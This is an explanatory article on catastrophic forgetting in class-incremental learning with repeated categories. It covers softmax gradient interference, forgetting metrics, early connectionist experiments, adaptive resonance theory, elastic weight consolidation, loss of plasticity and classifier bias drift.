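# Catastrophic forgetting in incremental learning and the spacing of repeated categories

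## What incremental learning is and how forgetting is measured

Incremental learning, which many papers call continual learning, means training a model on a stream of data whose content changes over time, without free access to earlier data. In ordinary training, by contrast, the whole dataset stays in storage and the training program samples from it at random until performance stops improving. In artificial neural networks, training on new material tends to cause an abrupt and large loss of performance on old material, called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that updating a large network on new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain the entire network on all the data from time to time, at great expense.

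In the most popular incremental learning experiments, a network trains on each category during only one period. In real environments, categories usually recur. A robot exploring a building might see chairs in one room, none in the next three, and then chairs again. How much a network forgets before a category returns, and how much it retains afterwards, may depend on how long the category was absent, how many times it had appeared before, and what the network trained on in between.

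### A classifier and one step of its training

Most of the experiments use a classifier, a network that takes an input such as a photograph and picks one category (or "class") from a list. The many layers before the final one, called shared layers because every category uses them, convert the photograph into a list of numbers called its features. The final layer has a separate set of weights for each category. It multiplies the features by a category's weights and adds up the products to get that category's score, or logit.

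Logits can take any value, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a photograph has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

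Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct category. The loss is 0.37 if the photograph shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog.

A gradient step then adjusts the weights. The training program takes a batch, a small group of examples, and computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability of its category, minus 1 if that category is correct. For the chicken photograph, this gives 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for the third category. A step against this gradient raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two. If the logits moved by exactly these amounts, the probability of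 chicken would rise from 0.69 to 0.78 and that of cat would fall from 0.21 to 0.14. The upward push on the correct category's logit always equals the combined downward pushes on the others, so training on chicken photographs also pushes the cat logit down.

### Why shuffled training keeps a category and a changing stream can lose it

On a chicken photograph, pressure against "cat" is what one wants. The trouble is that the same weights also serve the cat photographs. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive how far a step on one example changes the prediction on another. They study language models, where the "categories" are possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), but the algebra holds for any classifier with a softmax output. To a first approximation, a step on example *u* changes the log-probability of the right answer on example *o*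 by

learning rate × (gradient for *o* · gradient for *u*),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Gradients that point the same way help *o*, and gradients that point in opposite ways harm it. Ren and colleagues split this quantity into a part that arises in the final layer and a part that passes through the shared layers. The final-layer part is

learning rate × (*g*ₒ · *g*ᵤ) × (*h*ₒ · *h*ᵤ),

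where *h* is an example's list of features and *g* is the push on its logits, that is, the gradient above with its signs reversed.

Suppose the network already classifies a cat photograph well, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 for cat, chicken and dog. The push on the logits that would improve it further is (0.20, −0.10, −0.10). The push from a chicken photograph is (−0.21, 0.31, −0.10). The dot product of the two pushes is −0.063, so if the photographs have similar features, a training step on the chicken slightly lowers the cat photograph's probability of being a cat. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a feature dot product of 1, the change in the final layer alone lowers that probability from 0.80 to about 0.795. The shared layers also contribute, and through them one example can affect another even when their pushes on the logits barely overlap.

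One such step hardly matters in shuffled training, because the next batch probably contains a cat, whose gradient repairs the damage. Each batch is a random sample of the whole dataset, so the steps on average lower the combined loss for all categories. If the stream contains only chickens for a thousand steps, no cat gradient corrects the damage, and it can add up. The weights drift from values that suited the old categories towards values that suit the new ones. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget (2026)* attributes forgetting to such conflicts between gradients and to classifier drift, a related effect in the final layer in which training on new categories pulls the existing boundaries between categories towards the new ones.

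Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn two tasks when training mixes them but loses one when it trains on them in turn, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of the information in a learner's predictions, whatever happens to accuracy. It reports some forgetting in every deep-learning setting it examined, including training on data whose distribution never changes, so shuffled training avoids forgetting only in its net result. Forgetting is more concentrated when the data stream changes. When a small network was trained on a toy classification problem whose categories arrived in turn, the paper's measure of forgetting jumped at the boundary where the categories changed.

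### Streams in which categories vanish, stay or return

Researchers usually divide a stream into phases, also called "tasks" or "experiences", and each phase is a stretch of training on one fixed set of categories. The program may shuffle the data within a phase, but the content changes from one phase to the next. Streams differ in which categories may reappear in later phases.

In a class-incremental stream, each category appears in only one phase of training. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues call this the "no repetition" constraint in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021). In the usual example, a network trains on handwritten digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and must then tell all ten apart. Without any measure to prevent forgetting, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero because the network predicts only the most recent pair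 (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, 2026).

In a domain-incremental stream, every category appears in every phase and only the examples change. The same digits can be used here if the network has to answer "odd" or "even". Each pair contains one odd and one even digit, so both answers stay in use throughout, but the shapes that count as odd keep changing. Forgetting is usually milder in this setting.

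A class-incremental stream with repetition lies between these two. New categories can still appear in later phases, and old ones can return, in any pattern. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) treat the other two streams as the extremes of this family and build stream generators that move gradually from one to the other.

| Stream | Categories in each phase | Does a category return? |
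|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | A new set every time | Never |
| Class-incremental with repetition | Any mixture of new and old | Sometimes |
| Domain-incremental | All of them | In every phase |

The names are not quite settled. Van de Ven and his co-authors classify streams by what the network must work out at test time, and under their definition a class-incremental problem may include repetition. The stricter usage in the table is more convenient for discussing repetition.

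Natural repetition differs from replay, in which the learning program itself stores or generates old examples and trains on them again. The designer controls replay, whereas the environment determines which old categories return through natural repetition. Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues (2024) stress in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* that, as a result, replay typically draws on all earlier phases alongside the new data, while natural repetition may bring back only a few old categories at a time.

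### Accuracy, and the drop from its peak

The simplest measure is average accuracy, the share of unseen examples the network classifies correctly in each category, averaged over all categories. The result depends on which answers the test allows. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a test that reveals which phase an image came from, so that the network only has to choose between 8 and 9, with a test that allows all ten digits as answers. The second test is much harder, and it is the right one for a network whose categories come and go.

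Average accuracy can hide which tasks a network does badly on, because a network with 100% on an old task and 0% on a new one has the same average as a network with the scores reversed. For this reason, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues also report accuracy over all categories seen so far and accuracy over categories seen before but missing from the current phase. In one of their streams, built from the hundred image categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset, nine in ten categories returned in every phase and the rest had a 10% chance of returning. Plain training ended with an average accuracy of 58.0%, but its accuracy on the absent categories was 5.0%. Since the frequent categories were never absent, the 5.0% covers only the rare ones, which have little effect on the average.

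Neither figure shows whether accuracy was ever higher. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore measure forgetting as the best accuracy a task reached at any earlier point minus its accuracy now. If a task's accuracy after four successive phases is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, its forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure, backward transfer, starts from the accuracy right after the task's own phase, so it records a loss of only 0.2 and misses the rise to 0.8. The choice of starting point matters more when categories return, since accuracy may rise and fall many times.

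The drop from peak has its own flaw when a stream keeps adding categories. A digit 1 is easy to recognise when the only alternative is 0, and harder once 7 is a possible answer, so some of the drop would occur even in a network that had all the data at once. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization (2019)* argues that a drop due to newly added, confusable categories should not count as forgetting. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer comparisons made after every category has appeared, or against a network trained on the same categories in shuffled order.

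### Sixteen presentations in two orders

A presentation is one appearance of a category in the stream, either as a single batch or as a whole phase. For example, a stream might have sixteen single-category batches, four each of A, B, C and D. Blocked training finishes one category before starting the next, as in AAAABBBBCCCCDDDD. Interleaved training alternates them, as in ABCDABCDABCDABCD. The test comes right after the last batch.

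Frequency is the number of times a category appears in the whole stream, which is four for every category in both orders. The gap is the number of steps between one presentation of a category and the next, and the retention interval is the number of steps between its last presentation and the test. Co-occurrence describes which categories appear in the same batch or phase. Each batch here holds one category, but blocked training has four phases with one category each, while interleaved training amounts to a single phase that contains all four.

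| | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of A | 4 | 4 |
| Gap between presentations of A | 0 steps | 3 steps |
| Retention interval of A | 12 steps | 3 steps |
| Retention intervals of B, C and D | 8, 4 and 0 steps | 2, 1 and 0 steps |
| Categories in the same phase as A | None | B, C and D |

A higher score on A after interleaved training does not show that wider gaps help, because interleaving also changes the retention interval and co-occurrence. The network has three steps to forget A instead of twelve, and it trains on A alongside competing categories.

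Rearranging the stream can change A's spacing while holding its frequency and retention interval fixed. In the order BCDBCDBCDAAAABCD, every category still has four presentations and A still ends three steps before the test, but the gaps between A's presentations are zero. This order still differs from the interleaved one in co-occurrence and in when A first appears.

In real schedules too, an average gap can hide very long absences. *Beyond Class Marginals (2026)* compares ways of choosing stored examples for replay, with 200 categories in memory and eight examples per step. One method picks categories at random at each step, with equal chances for all. Another goes through a shuffled list of the categories and reshuffles it when it runs out. If a category that appears in two consecutive steps has a gap of 1, the mean gap is 24.82 steps for random picking and 25.00 for the shuffled list.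 The means should be close, since categories appear equally often under both methods. But the longest gap over 3,000 steps is 263 for random picking and 49 for the shuffled list. The schedules also differ in which categories appear together, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments do not isolate the effect of gap length.

### Two failures that resemble forgetting

A network may do badly on category A at test time because it never learned A. Chaudhry and colleagues call this intransigence, and they measure it by training a reference network on all the data so far and subtracting the incremental network's accuracy on the newest task from the reference network's. If accuracy on A is 10% after a long absence, it may have fallen from 90%, or it may have peaked at only 15%. The drop from peak is 0.80 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so a method that barely learns anything will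 show little forgetting by this measure. Failure to learn is easy to mistake for forgetting when presentations are short or rare, because a category may leave the stream before the network has learned it.

After long training on a changing stream, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Ren and colleagues trace both this and forgetting to the same kind of update. They describe forgetting as the harm that a training step does to an existing prediction, whereas loss of plasticity builds up as many steps alter the final layer until it passes weaker learning signals back to the layers below. When a category returns and the network is slow to relearn it, either problem could be the cause.

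## The first experiments and the stability-plasticity trade-off

Researchers long treated forgetting old material and failing to learn new material as opposite faults, so that fixing one would cause the other. The idea dates from the 1980s, when psychologists built small neural networks as models of human memory and found that the networks forgot in a way that people don't.

### Addition facts and word lists

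In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add small numbers. It had 28 input units, a middle layer of 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Two groups of twelve input units stood for the two digits, and the other four stood for the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 3 and 4 shared two units and 3 and 5 shared one. The network learned the whole addition table when training drew problems from it at random. But children learn the easy sums first, and McCloskey and Cohen wanted to see what would happen if the network did too.

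They began with the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 1 + 9, and 2 + 1 to 9 + 1). Once the network had mastered these, they switched to the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9, and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2) and kept testing the ones. One pass through the twos cut accuracy on the ones from 100% to 57%, and a second cut it to 30%. Accuracy was 20% after five passes, 1% after ten and 0% after fifteen. During the first passes, accuracy fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets and so were trained throughout.

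Their second experiment was based on a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned a list of pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (such as *dax* and *regal*), and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network an equivalent task, with extra input units to indicate which list the answer should come from. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost practically all of the first list before it gave any correct answers from the second. When tested on a first-list pair, it tended to produce output resembling the second-list adjective. McCloskey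 and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with a different task. His networks learned to reproduce each input pattern at the output, and he used the quality of the copy to measure whether the network had seen the pattern before. The networks quickly forgot well-learned patterns once training moved on to others. As they learned more, they also became worse, or only erratically better, at telling studied patterns from new ones, whereas people improve with study. This can happen when a network trained on enough patterns learns to copy any input, so that it reproduces new patterns as well as studied ones. The networks forgot less when Ratcliff trained patterns in groups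 instead of one at a time, but they still forgot a great deal.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, examined how much of this forgetting was due to the networks and how much to the training order. They rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the collapse. Of sixteen ones problems, the network solved 8.6 on average after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. They then objected that schools don't teach this way, since children get a few old sums on every new worksheet. They therefore trained the network in five stages of ten passes each, phasing in the twos, threes, fours and fives while slowly phasing out the ones. The ones were absent from the fifth stage. After 35 passes without them, and 2,730 training trials on other problems, the network still solved 91% of them.

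This is an early demonstration that a network can retain a category through a long absence after the category has kept recurring for a while. The cause is unclear because the gradual schedule changed more than the timing. It showed the network each ones problem sixty times before the final absence, against forty in the collapsed version, and it mixed the ones problems with the problems that competed with them. Hetherington and Seidenberg were cautious about generalising from toy simulations, including their own.

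They also found that the weights had kept some knowledge of the ones that no longer showed in the network's answers. Training on the twos had cut accuracy on the ones to 12.5%, but three passes of retraining brought it back to 86.3%, and the network relearned the ones faster than it learned an equally hard new set.

### The dilemma, and one design that escapes it

Stephen Grossberg, who works on mathematical models of the brain, had already named the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, notes that people can quickly learn a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting their family's faces, and that any system that learns fast from a changing world must be able to do the same. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, write that a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant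 new events but remain stable in response to irrelevant or often repeated ones.

Grossberg thinks the parts of the brain that control movement should overwrite what they learned earlier, because the commands that suit an infant's arm are useless to an adult. The stability-plasticity dilemma is about perception and knowledge, where old learning stays true.

Stephen Grossberg's answer to the stability-plasticity trade-off is adaptive resonance theory (ART), which he developed with Gail Carpenter. An ART network sorts inputs into categories without labels. It processes each input in the following steps.

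1. The input produces a pattern of activity across a layer of feature units.
2. Weighted connections carry this pattern to a layer of category units. The category unit with the strongest total wins and suppresses the others.
3. The winning unit sends back down a stored pattern, a prototype of the features its category normally has.
4. The network compares the prototype with the input. If the match reaches a threshold called vigilance, the category accepts the input and its weights move towards it.
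5. If the match falls short, a reset signal switches off the winning unit for as long as the input lasts, and the next strongest category has its turn.
6. If no existing category matches well enough, an unused category unit takes the input and starts a new category.

Carpenter and Grossberg illustrate the matching with two pairs of patterns. The patterns in the first pair have three features each and agree on two, while those in the second have 31 each and agree on 30. If one measures the match as the share of the input's features that the prototype contains, the first pair scores 0.67 and the second 0.97. At a vigilance of 0.8, the network would separate the first pair by opening a new category and merge the second, dropping the mismatched feature from the prototype as noise. A vigilance of 0.98 would split both pairs. Vigilance can also change during learning. It rises when the network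 makes a mistake and receives negative feedback, which makes the categories finer.

What protects old categories is a condition built into the learning rule. In simplified form,

rate of change of a weight = constant × category unit's activity × (feature unit's activity − weight).

When the category unit is inactive, the whole expression is zero and the weight doesn't change. In the softmax classifiers described earlier, by contrast, every chicken photograph lowers the cat score. In an ART network, an absent category's weights change only if another input resembles the category closely enough to select it and pass the vigilance test. Otherwise, a gap of ten steps has the same effect as a gap of ten thousand, and when the category returns, a familiar input activates it directly, without a search.

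The design has drawbacks. Each new category uses up a unit, and high vigilance produces many categories. In the simpler versions, the categories depend on the order in which the data arrive, even though the system is meant to cope with any order. The system Carpenter and Grossberg describe also has a fixed set of feature detectors, so it never has to learn the shared layers that a modern image classifier learns from scratch, where much of the interference happens.

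### Overlapping representations

The psychologist Robert French attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap between hidden representations. In most networks, each input activates many hidden units to some degree, and each hidden unit helps represent many inputs. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. For (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), it is zero, so learning one pattern can't change the connections to the output that the other uses.

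Ren and colleagues' formula for the final layer leads to the same conclusion. It includes the product of two feature lists, so if the lists have no active entries in common, the product is zero and there is no interference in that layer.

French tried to reduce forgetting by encouraging the network to use fewer hidden units for each input. His method, activation sharpening, slightly raised the activation of the one or two most active hidden units at every training step, lowered the rest, and adjusted the input weights to preserve the change. He tested it on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units, which first learned eleven associations and then a twelfth. Relearning one of the original eleven took the ordinary network 330 training cycles on average. With one sharpened unit it took 81 cycles, with two it took 53, and with three it took 175. With four or more, sharpening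 no longer helped.

French also noticed that an ordinary network trained on an association a thousand times loses it as fast as one trained on it a hundred times. In blocked training, then, showing an old category more often may not protect it at all.

French expected sharpening to reduce a network's ability to generalise, though he had not yet measured by how much. A network can respond to a new bird as it does to the birds it knows because their representations overlap, and sharpening reduces that overlap. A look-up table has no overlap because it stores each item in its own slot. It never forgets old items when new ones come in, but it has no answer for an item it hasn't stored.

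### Two memory systems

McClelland and colleagues took this conflict as a clue to how brains work. People with damage to the hippocampus have great trouble forming new memories. They also lose memories from the period before the damage, while older ones survive. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance, while those with later damage kept much more of the memory. Fading alone would produce the opposite pattern, so something about the memory changes over time until it no longer depends on the hippocampus.

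Their theory, complementary learning systems, proposes that the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a form that keeps it separate from existing knowledge. The hippocampus then reinstates the experience many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each reinstatement changes the connections there a little. Other experiences arrive between reinstatements, so the neocortex learns the new material interleaved with them.

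A simulation showed why this might be worthwhile. The researchers trained a network on facts about eight living things, including robins, canaries, salmon and oaks, for 500 passes through the data. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In one condition, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. The network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that can swim but can't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish do swim and can't fly, but its answers about birds became much worse. In the other condition, they added the penguin facts to the full set and continued training. The network learned about the penguin more slowly, even counting only the steps on which the penguin appeared, but its other knowledge hardly suffered.

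So much for interleaving, but why should the learning also be slow? McClelland and colleagues give a statistical reason. Suppose a connection has to settle on the average of some quantity *x* that varies from one experience to the next, and that each experience changes the weight *w* by

Δ*w* = *ε* (*x* − *w*),

where *ε* is the learning rate. With *ε* = 1 the weight simply copies the latest experience. With a smaller *ε* it becomes a running average over a longer stretch of the past. If the experiences are independent of one another, the variance of *w* eventually settles at *ε* / (2 − *ε*) times the variance of *x*. That is a third for *ε* = 0.5 and about one two-hundredth for *ε* = 0.01. The more accurate learner pays in speed: when the true average changes, the fast one covers half the distance in a single step, and the slow one needs 69.

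They add a reason specific to gradient descent. Each weight's gradient is correct only while the other weights stay roughly where they are, so if all the weights change a lot at once, the changes undermine one another.

Slow learning does not protect against forgetting unless experiences are interleaved. If every experience for a year concerned penguins, a slow running average would still end up at the penguin value, only later than a fast one. The theory therefore requires the neocortex to receive a fair sample of the world, which the hippocampus supplies. Machine learning researchers borrowed this idea as replay.

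Animal brains can also show something like catastrophic forgetting. In one set of experiments, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. The return to 40 took as long as the earlier switch, with no savings from the original training. Rats that had learned both durations over the same period could later shift between them quickly. McClelland and colleagues describe a human parallel, citing a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that highly repetitive hand movements can blur the brain's map of the affected limb and that varied exercises can restore it.

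### Whether protecting the old must cost the new

These lines of work left behind an argument that still shapes the field:

1. A network keeps what it knows about old material in the same weights that it uses for new material.
2. Learning new material moves those weights, and the movement damages the old knowledge.
3. So whatever protects the old knowledge, by restraining the weights, makes new learning slower or worse.

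Networks can reduce how much their inputs share weights by using sparse codes, in which each input uses only a small part of the network. In sparse distributed memory, a design by Pentti Kanerva that French discusses, each item is stored in about a thousand of a million locations. Two items rarely use the same locations, so the memory takes in new items without harming old ones until it holds somewhat less than 100,000. Below that limit there is hardly any trade-off between stability and plasticity. Once the memory reaches it, old items degrade and new ones can't be stored, so both are lost. Sparse codes also generalise less well, which this argument leaves out.

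The claim that changing the weights does damage is the weaker half of the argument. Networks usually have many weight settings that suit the old material about equally well, and moving between them does no harm. Since mixed training can find a setting that handles both old and new material, harmless changes often exist, but plain gradient descent on the new data has nothing to steer it towards them. Spare capacity alone didn't help the early networks find them. Hetherington and Seidenberg saw much the same forgetting with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, and Ratcliff found that extra hidden units made no difference.

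In 1993 McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they trained a network on a random sample from a domain with a lot of internal regularity, such as the spellings and sounds of English words, before giving it new items in sequence. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a report from the same period, lists this kind of pretraining alongside techniques that separate the hidden representations. Pretraining probably helps because new words follow the patterns of the old ones, so learning them requires only small changes that mostly agree with what the network already does.

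Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to steer the weights directly. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to A. The estimate, *F*, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers with respect to that weight. While training on task B, it then minimises

loss on B + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F* × (weight − its value after A)²,

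where the sum runs over all weights and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Each weight is on a spring, which is stiff if the weight was important and slack if it wasn't.

A single weight illustrates the effect on the trade-off. Suppose task A left the weight at 0, and the loss on task B is half the squared distance from 1. With *λ* = 1, the weight settles at 1 / (1 + *F*). If *F* = 0, it reaches 1, and protecting A does not hinder learning B. If *F* = 9, it stops at 0.1, which preserves A but leaves B almost unlearned. Protection therefore hinders learning B only where both tasks depend on the same weight and need different values for it. How much this matters in a particular network depends on how common such weights are.

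They probably become more common in a long stream, since each finished task makes more weights harder to change. A penalty of this kind also can't replace training that compares categories. If cats and chickens never appear in the same phase, the network gets no such training, even if the penalty holds the cat weights still.

Loss of plasticity is the most serious problem for the idea that stability and plasticity are two ends of a single scale. If they were, a network with no protection against forgetting would forget a great deal but keep learning new tasks as well as ever. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks without such protection on thousands of image tasks in turn, each a choice between two categories. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the two-thousandth task,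 about the same as a network without hidden layers. The networks were losing the ability to learn new tasks as well as forgetting the old ones.

Networks can lose plasticity in several ways. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative. If training pushes a unit into that state for every example, its gradient also becomes zero, and updates to its own weights can no longer revive it. The remedies have little to do with protecting old knowledge. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* names layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, and weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. It also reports that some researchers argue the loss of plasticity is partly an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, and that networks in a gradually drifting environment might keep their plasticity. This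 objection also matters for incremental learning research, where most streams switch abruptly.

The argument holds only in a narrower form than the original. When two sets of material require conflicting changes to the same weights in a particular network, protecting what it learned from one makes it worse at the other. But a network that forgets less does not necessarily learn less, and one that learns badly has not necessarily retained any of its earlier learning.

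### Was forgetting the wrong problem?

Opinions have diverged on how much forgetting matters. In 2024 van de Ven and colleagues wrote that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually, and that catastrophic forgetting is the most striking sign of this deficit. The more recent essay argues that the field had concentrated on the wrong problems.

It argues in part that the damage is often superficial. Several studies have found that interference is strongest in a network's last layers, while the earlier layers still hold information about old tasks, so retraining the output layers recovers much of what seemed lost. This fits the quick relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw in 1989.

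Most of the essay's argument is about scale. Continual learning research mostly used small networks and many tasks. Wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because the gradients of different tasks affect fewer of the same weights and conflict less. Pretrained networks forget less than randomly initialized ones, and the advantage grows with size. Large language models are trained in stages on very different data, from general text to dialogue to reinforcement learning, and the essay reasons that this would not work if interference were still severe. In its view, the real shortcoming is that language models still use past learning to speed up future learning much less reliably than one would expect. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts, by comparison, learns the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result.

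The point about cumulative learning seems right, and the old experiments could not have revealed it. But the argument from pipelines gives less reason to stop worrying about forgetting than it seems to. A language model is trained in a handful of stages, while a robot or a deployed classifier might face hundreds. Developers also guard against forgetting by adding intermediate stages to soften the change in data, penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, or updating only a small subset of the weights. The essay itself lists these measures, and grants that large models reduce interference and loss of plasticity but do not eliminate them. Most of these precautions would be unnecessary if interference were no longer a constraint. A pipeline can also work well overall while the model forgets things that nobody tests for.

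Technical work from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion. Sanati and colleagues found some forgetting even in shuffled training. If Ren and colleagues are right that forgetting and loss of plasticity come from the same kind of update, accepting more of one may not reduce the other.

The disagreement is partly about which cases one has in mind. The essay cites a preprint by its author and colleagues on why larger language models learn more than smaller ones. They argue that larger models suffer less interference, so they retain what they have learned about rare patterns until those patterns next appear in the data, while smaller models lose it in the meantime. If they are right, larger models still forget, but an item can stay out of the training stream for longer before they lose it.

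## How a category is forgotten while absent, and what its return does to the others

A network forgets an absent category because it keeps training on the others. In the final layer, the direction and rough speed of the change in the category's score follow from simple algebra. The shared layers change less predictably, and researchers disagree about how much of the forgetting happens there. When the category returns, training on its examples pushes down the scores of all the other categories, and the push is stronger the more the network has forgotten.

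### Pushes with a single sign

The final layer usually adds a constant, called the bias, to each category's score, whatever the photograph shows. The bias has the same gradient as the logit. While a category A is absent, it is never the correct answer, so this gradient is *p*(A), the probability that the network gives A on a photograph of something else. That probability is always positive, so every training example lowers A's bias. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) derives the signs of these gradients and concludes that the network tends to give smaller probabilities to earlier categories.

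In shuffled training, photographs of A supply upward pushes that balance these. Taking A out of the stream leaves only the downward ones.

*Incremental Sequence Labeling* (2024), a study of networks that tag words in text, shows that the push from a new category's example on an old category's weights is proportional to the old category's probability. The pushes therefore shrink as A's score falls, because *p*(A) falls with it.

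A simplified model turns this into a rate. Suppose that only A's bias moves, that the other logits stay put, and that the network starts by giving A a small probability *p*₀ on every photograph of another category. Because softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, a fall of *d* in A's bias multiplies this small probability by about *e*^(−*d*). Each step then adds *ηp*₀*e*^(−*d*) to the fall, where *η* is the learning rate. Treating the steps as a continuous process gives, after *g* steps without A,

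fall in A's bias ≈ ln(1 + *ηp*₀*g*).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.05, *ηp*₀ is 0.005. The bias has fallen by 0.05 after 10 steps, 0.41 after 100 and 1.79 after 1,000. The last 100 of those 1,000 steps lower it by only 0.09.

The model leaves out A's weights, which also move. Training on each example subtracts its features, multiplied by *ηp*(A), from those weights. Suppose the features of any two photographs of the other categories have a dot product of 20. A's score on those photographs then starts to fall 21 times as fast, and drops by 0.72 after 10 steps instead of 0.05. The bias moves less, by 0.12 after 100 steps instead of 0.41, because the probability that drives it shrinks sooner. On A's own photographs, how far the score falls depends on how closely their features resemble those of the other categories.

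### The bias in a trained network

*Beyond Class Marginals* measures this effect directly. The researchers trained one image classifier on CIFAR-100 and another on the 200 categories of Tiny-ImageNet, in class-incremental streams with replay. Each step used 32 new images and eight replayed from memory, with a learning rate of 0.03. The researchers then found the stretches of training in which a category was still in memory but appeared in neither the new images nor the replayed ones, and recorded how far its bias had moved. The averages below come from ten runs in which the program chose the categories for replay at random.

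| Steps from one replay of the category to the next | Change in bias, CIFAR-100 | Change in bias, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | −0.0019 | −0.0013 |
| 5–8 | −0.0034 | −0.0023 |
| 9–16 | −0.0048 | −0.0034 |
| 17–32 | −0.0066 | −0.0049 |
| 33 or more | −0.0093 | −0.0073 |

The bias was lower after every one of these absences, as the derivation predicts, and longer absences lowered it further, but the sizes of the shifts fit less well. For shifts this small the logarithm is nearly linear, so an absence eight times as long should produce a shift about eight times as large. On CIFAR-100, the longest absences were at least eight times as long as the shortest, but the shift was only about five times as large. Changes in the weights could explain part of the difference, since they reduce *p*(A) without showing up in the bias. The rows also mix different categories and stages of training. Short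 absences are probably more common early on, when the memory holds few categories and each gets a larger share of the probability.

The measurement applies to a linear final layer with biases, whereas the paper's main accuracy experiments used a classifier without them. For each new image, the loss also masked (left out of the softmax) any earlier category missing from the current group, so only the eight stored images lowered an absent category's bias. In plain training the new images would lower it too, so it would probably fall faster. Momentum and weight decay, which many training programs use, also change the bias, though not necessarily in the same direction. A lower bias doesn't guarantee a lower score on every photograph, because the shared layers can move the score either way.

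### The current categories gain more than the absent one loses

The bias alone can't account for catastrophic forgetting. If a network gives A a probability of 0.95 on A's own photographs, 1,000 steps without A reduce this to 0.76 in the simplified model, and reaching 0.10 would take 34,000 steps. Real networks forget much faster. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step and found severe forgetting within the first few steps on new material when nothing protected what they had already learned.

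Most of the change in the final layer is probably to the new categories' weights, not A's. On each example, the correct category receives the whole upward push, while A receives only part of the downward push. If the network initially gives a new category almost no probability, that category's logit receives a push of nearly 1, about twenty times the 0.05 that A receives in the example above. The new category's weights also move towards the features of its photographs, which raises its score on any photograph of A that shares those features.

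*Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework* (2022) compares average logits after each phase and finds them much higher for the newest categories than for older ones, even with replay. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at the final layer of a network that had learned the ten CIFAR-10 categories two at a time. The two newest categories had the largest weights and biases, and most of the imbalance in the biases came from changes to the pair trained just before them. We would expect this from the derivation, because a category that has just left the stream still gets high probabilities and is therefore pushed down most, while one that left long ago already gets low probabilities and changes little.

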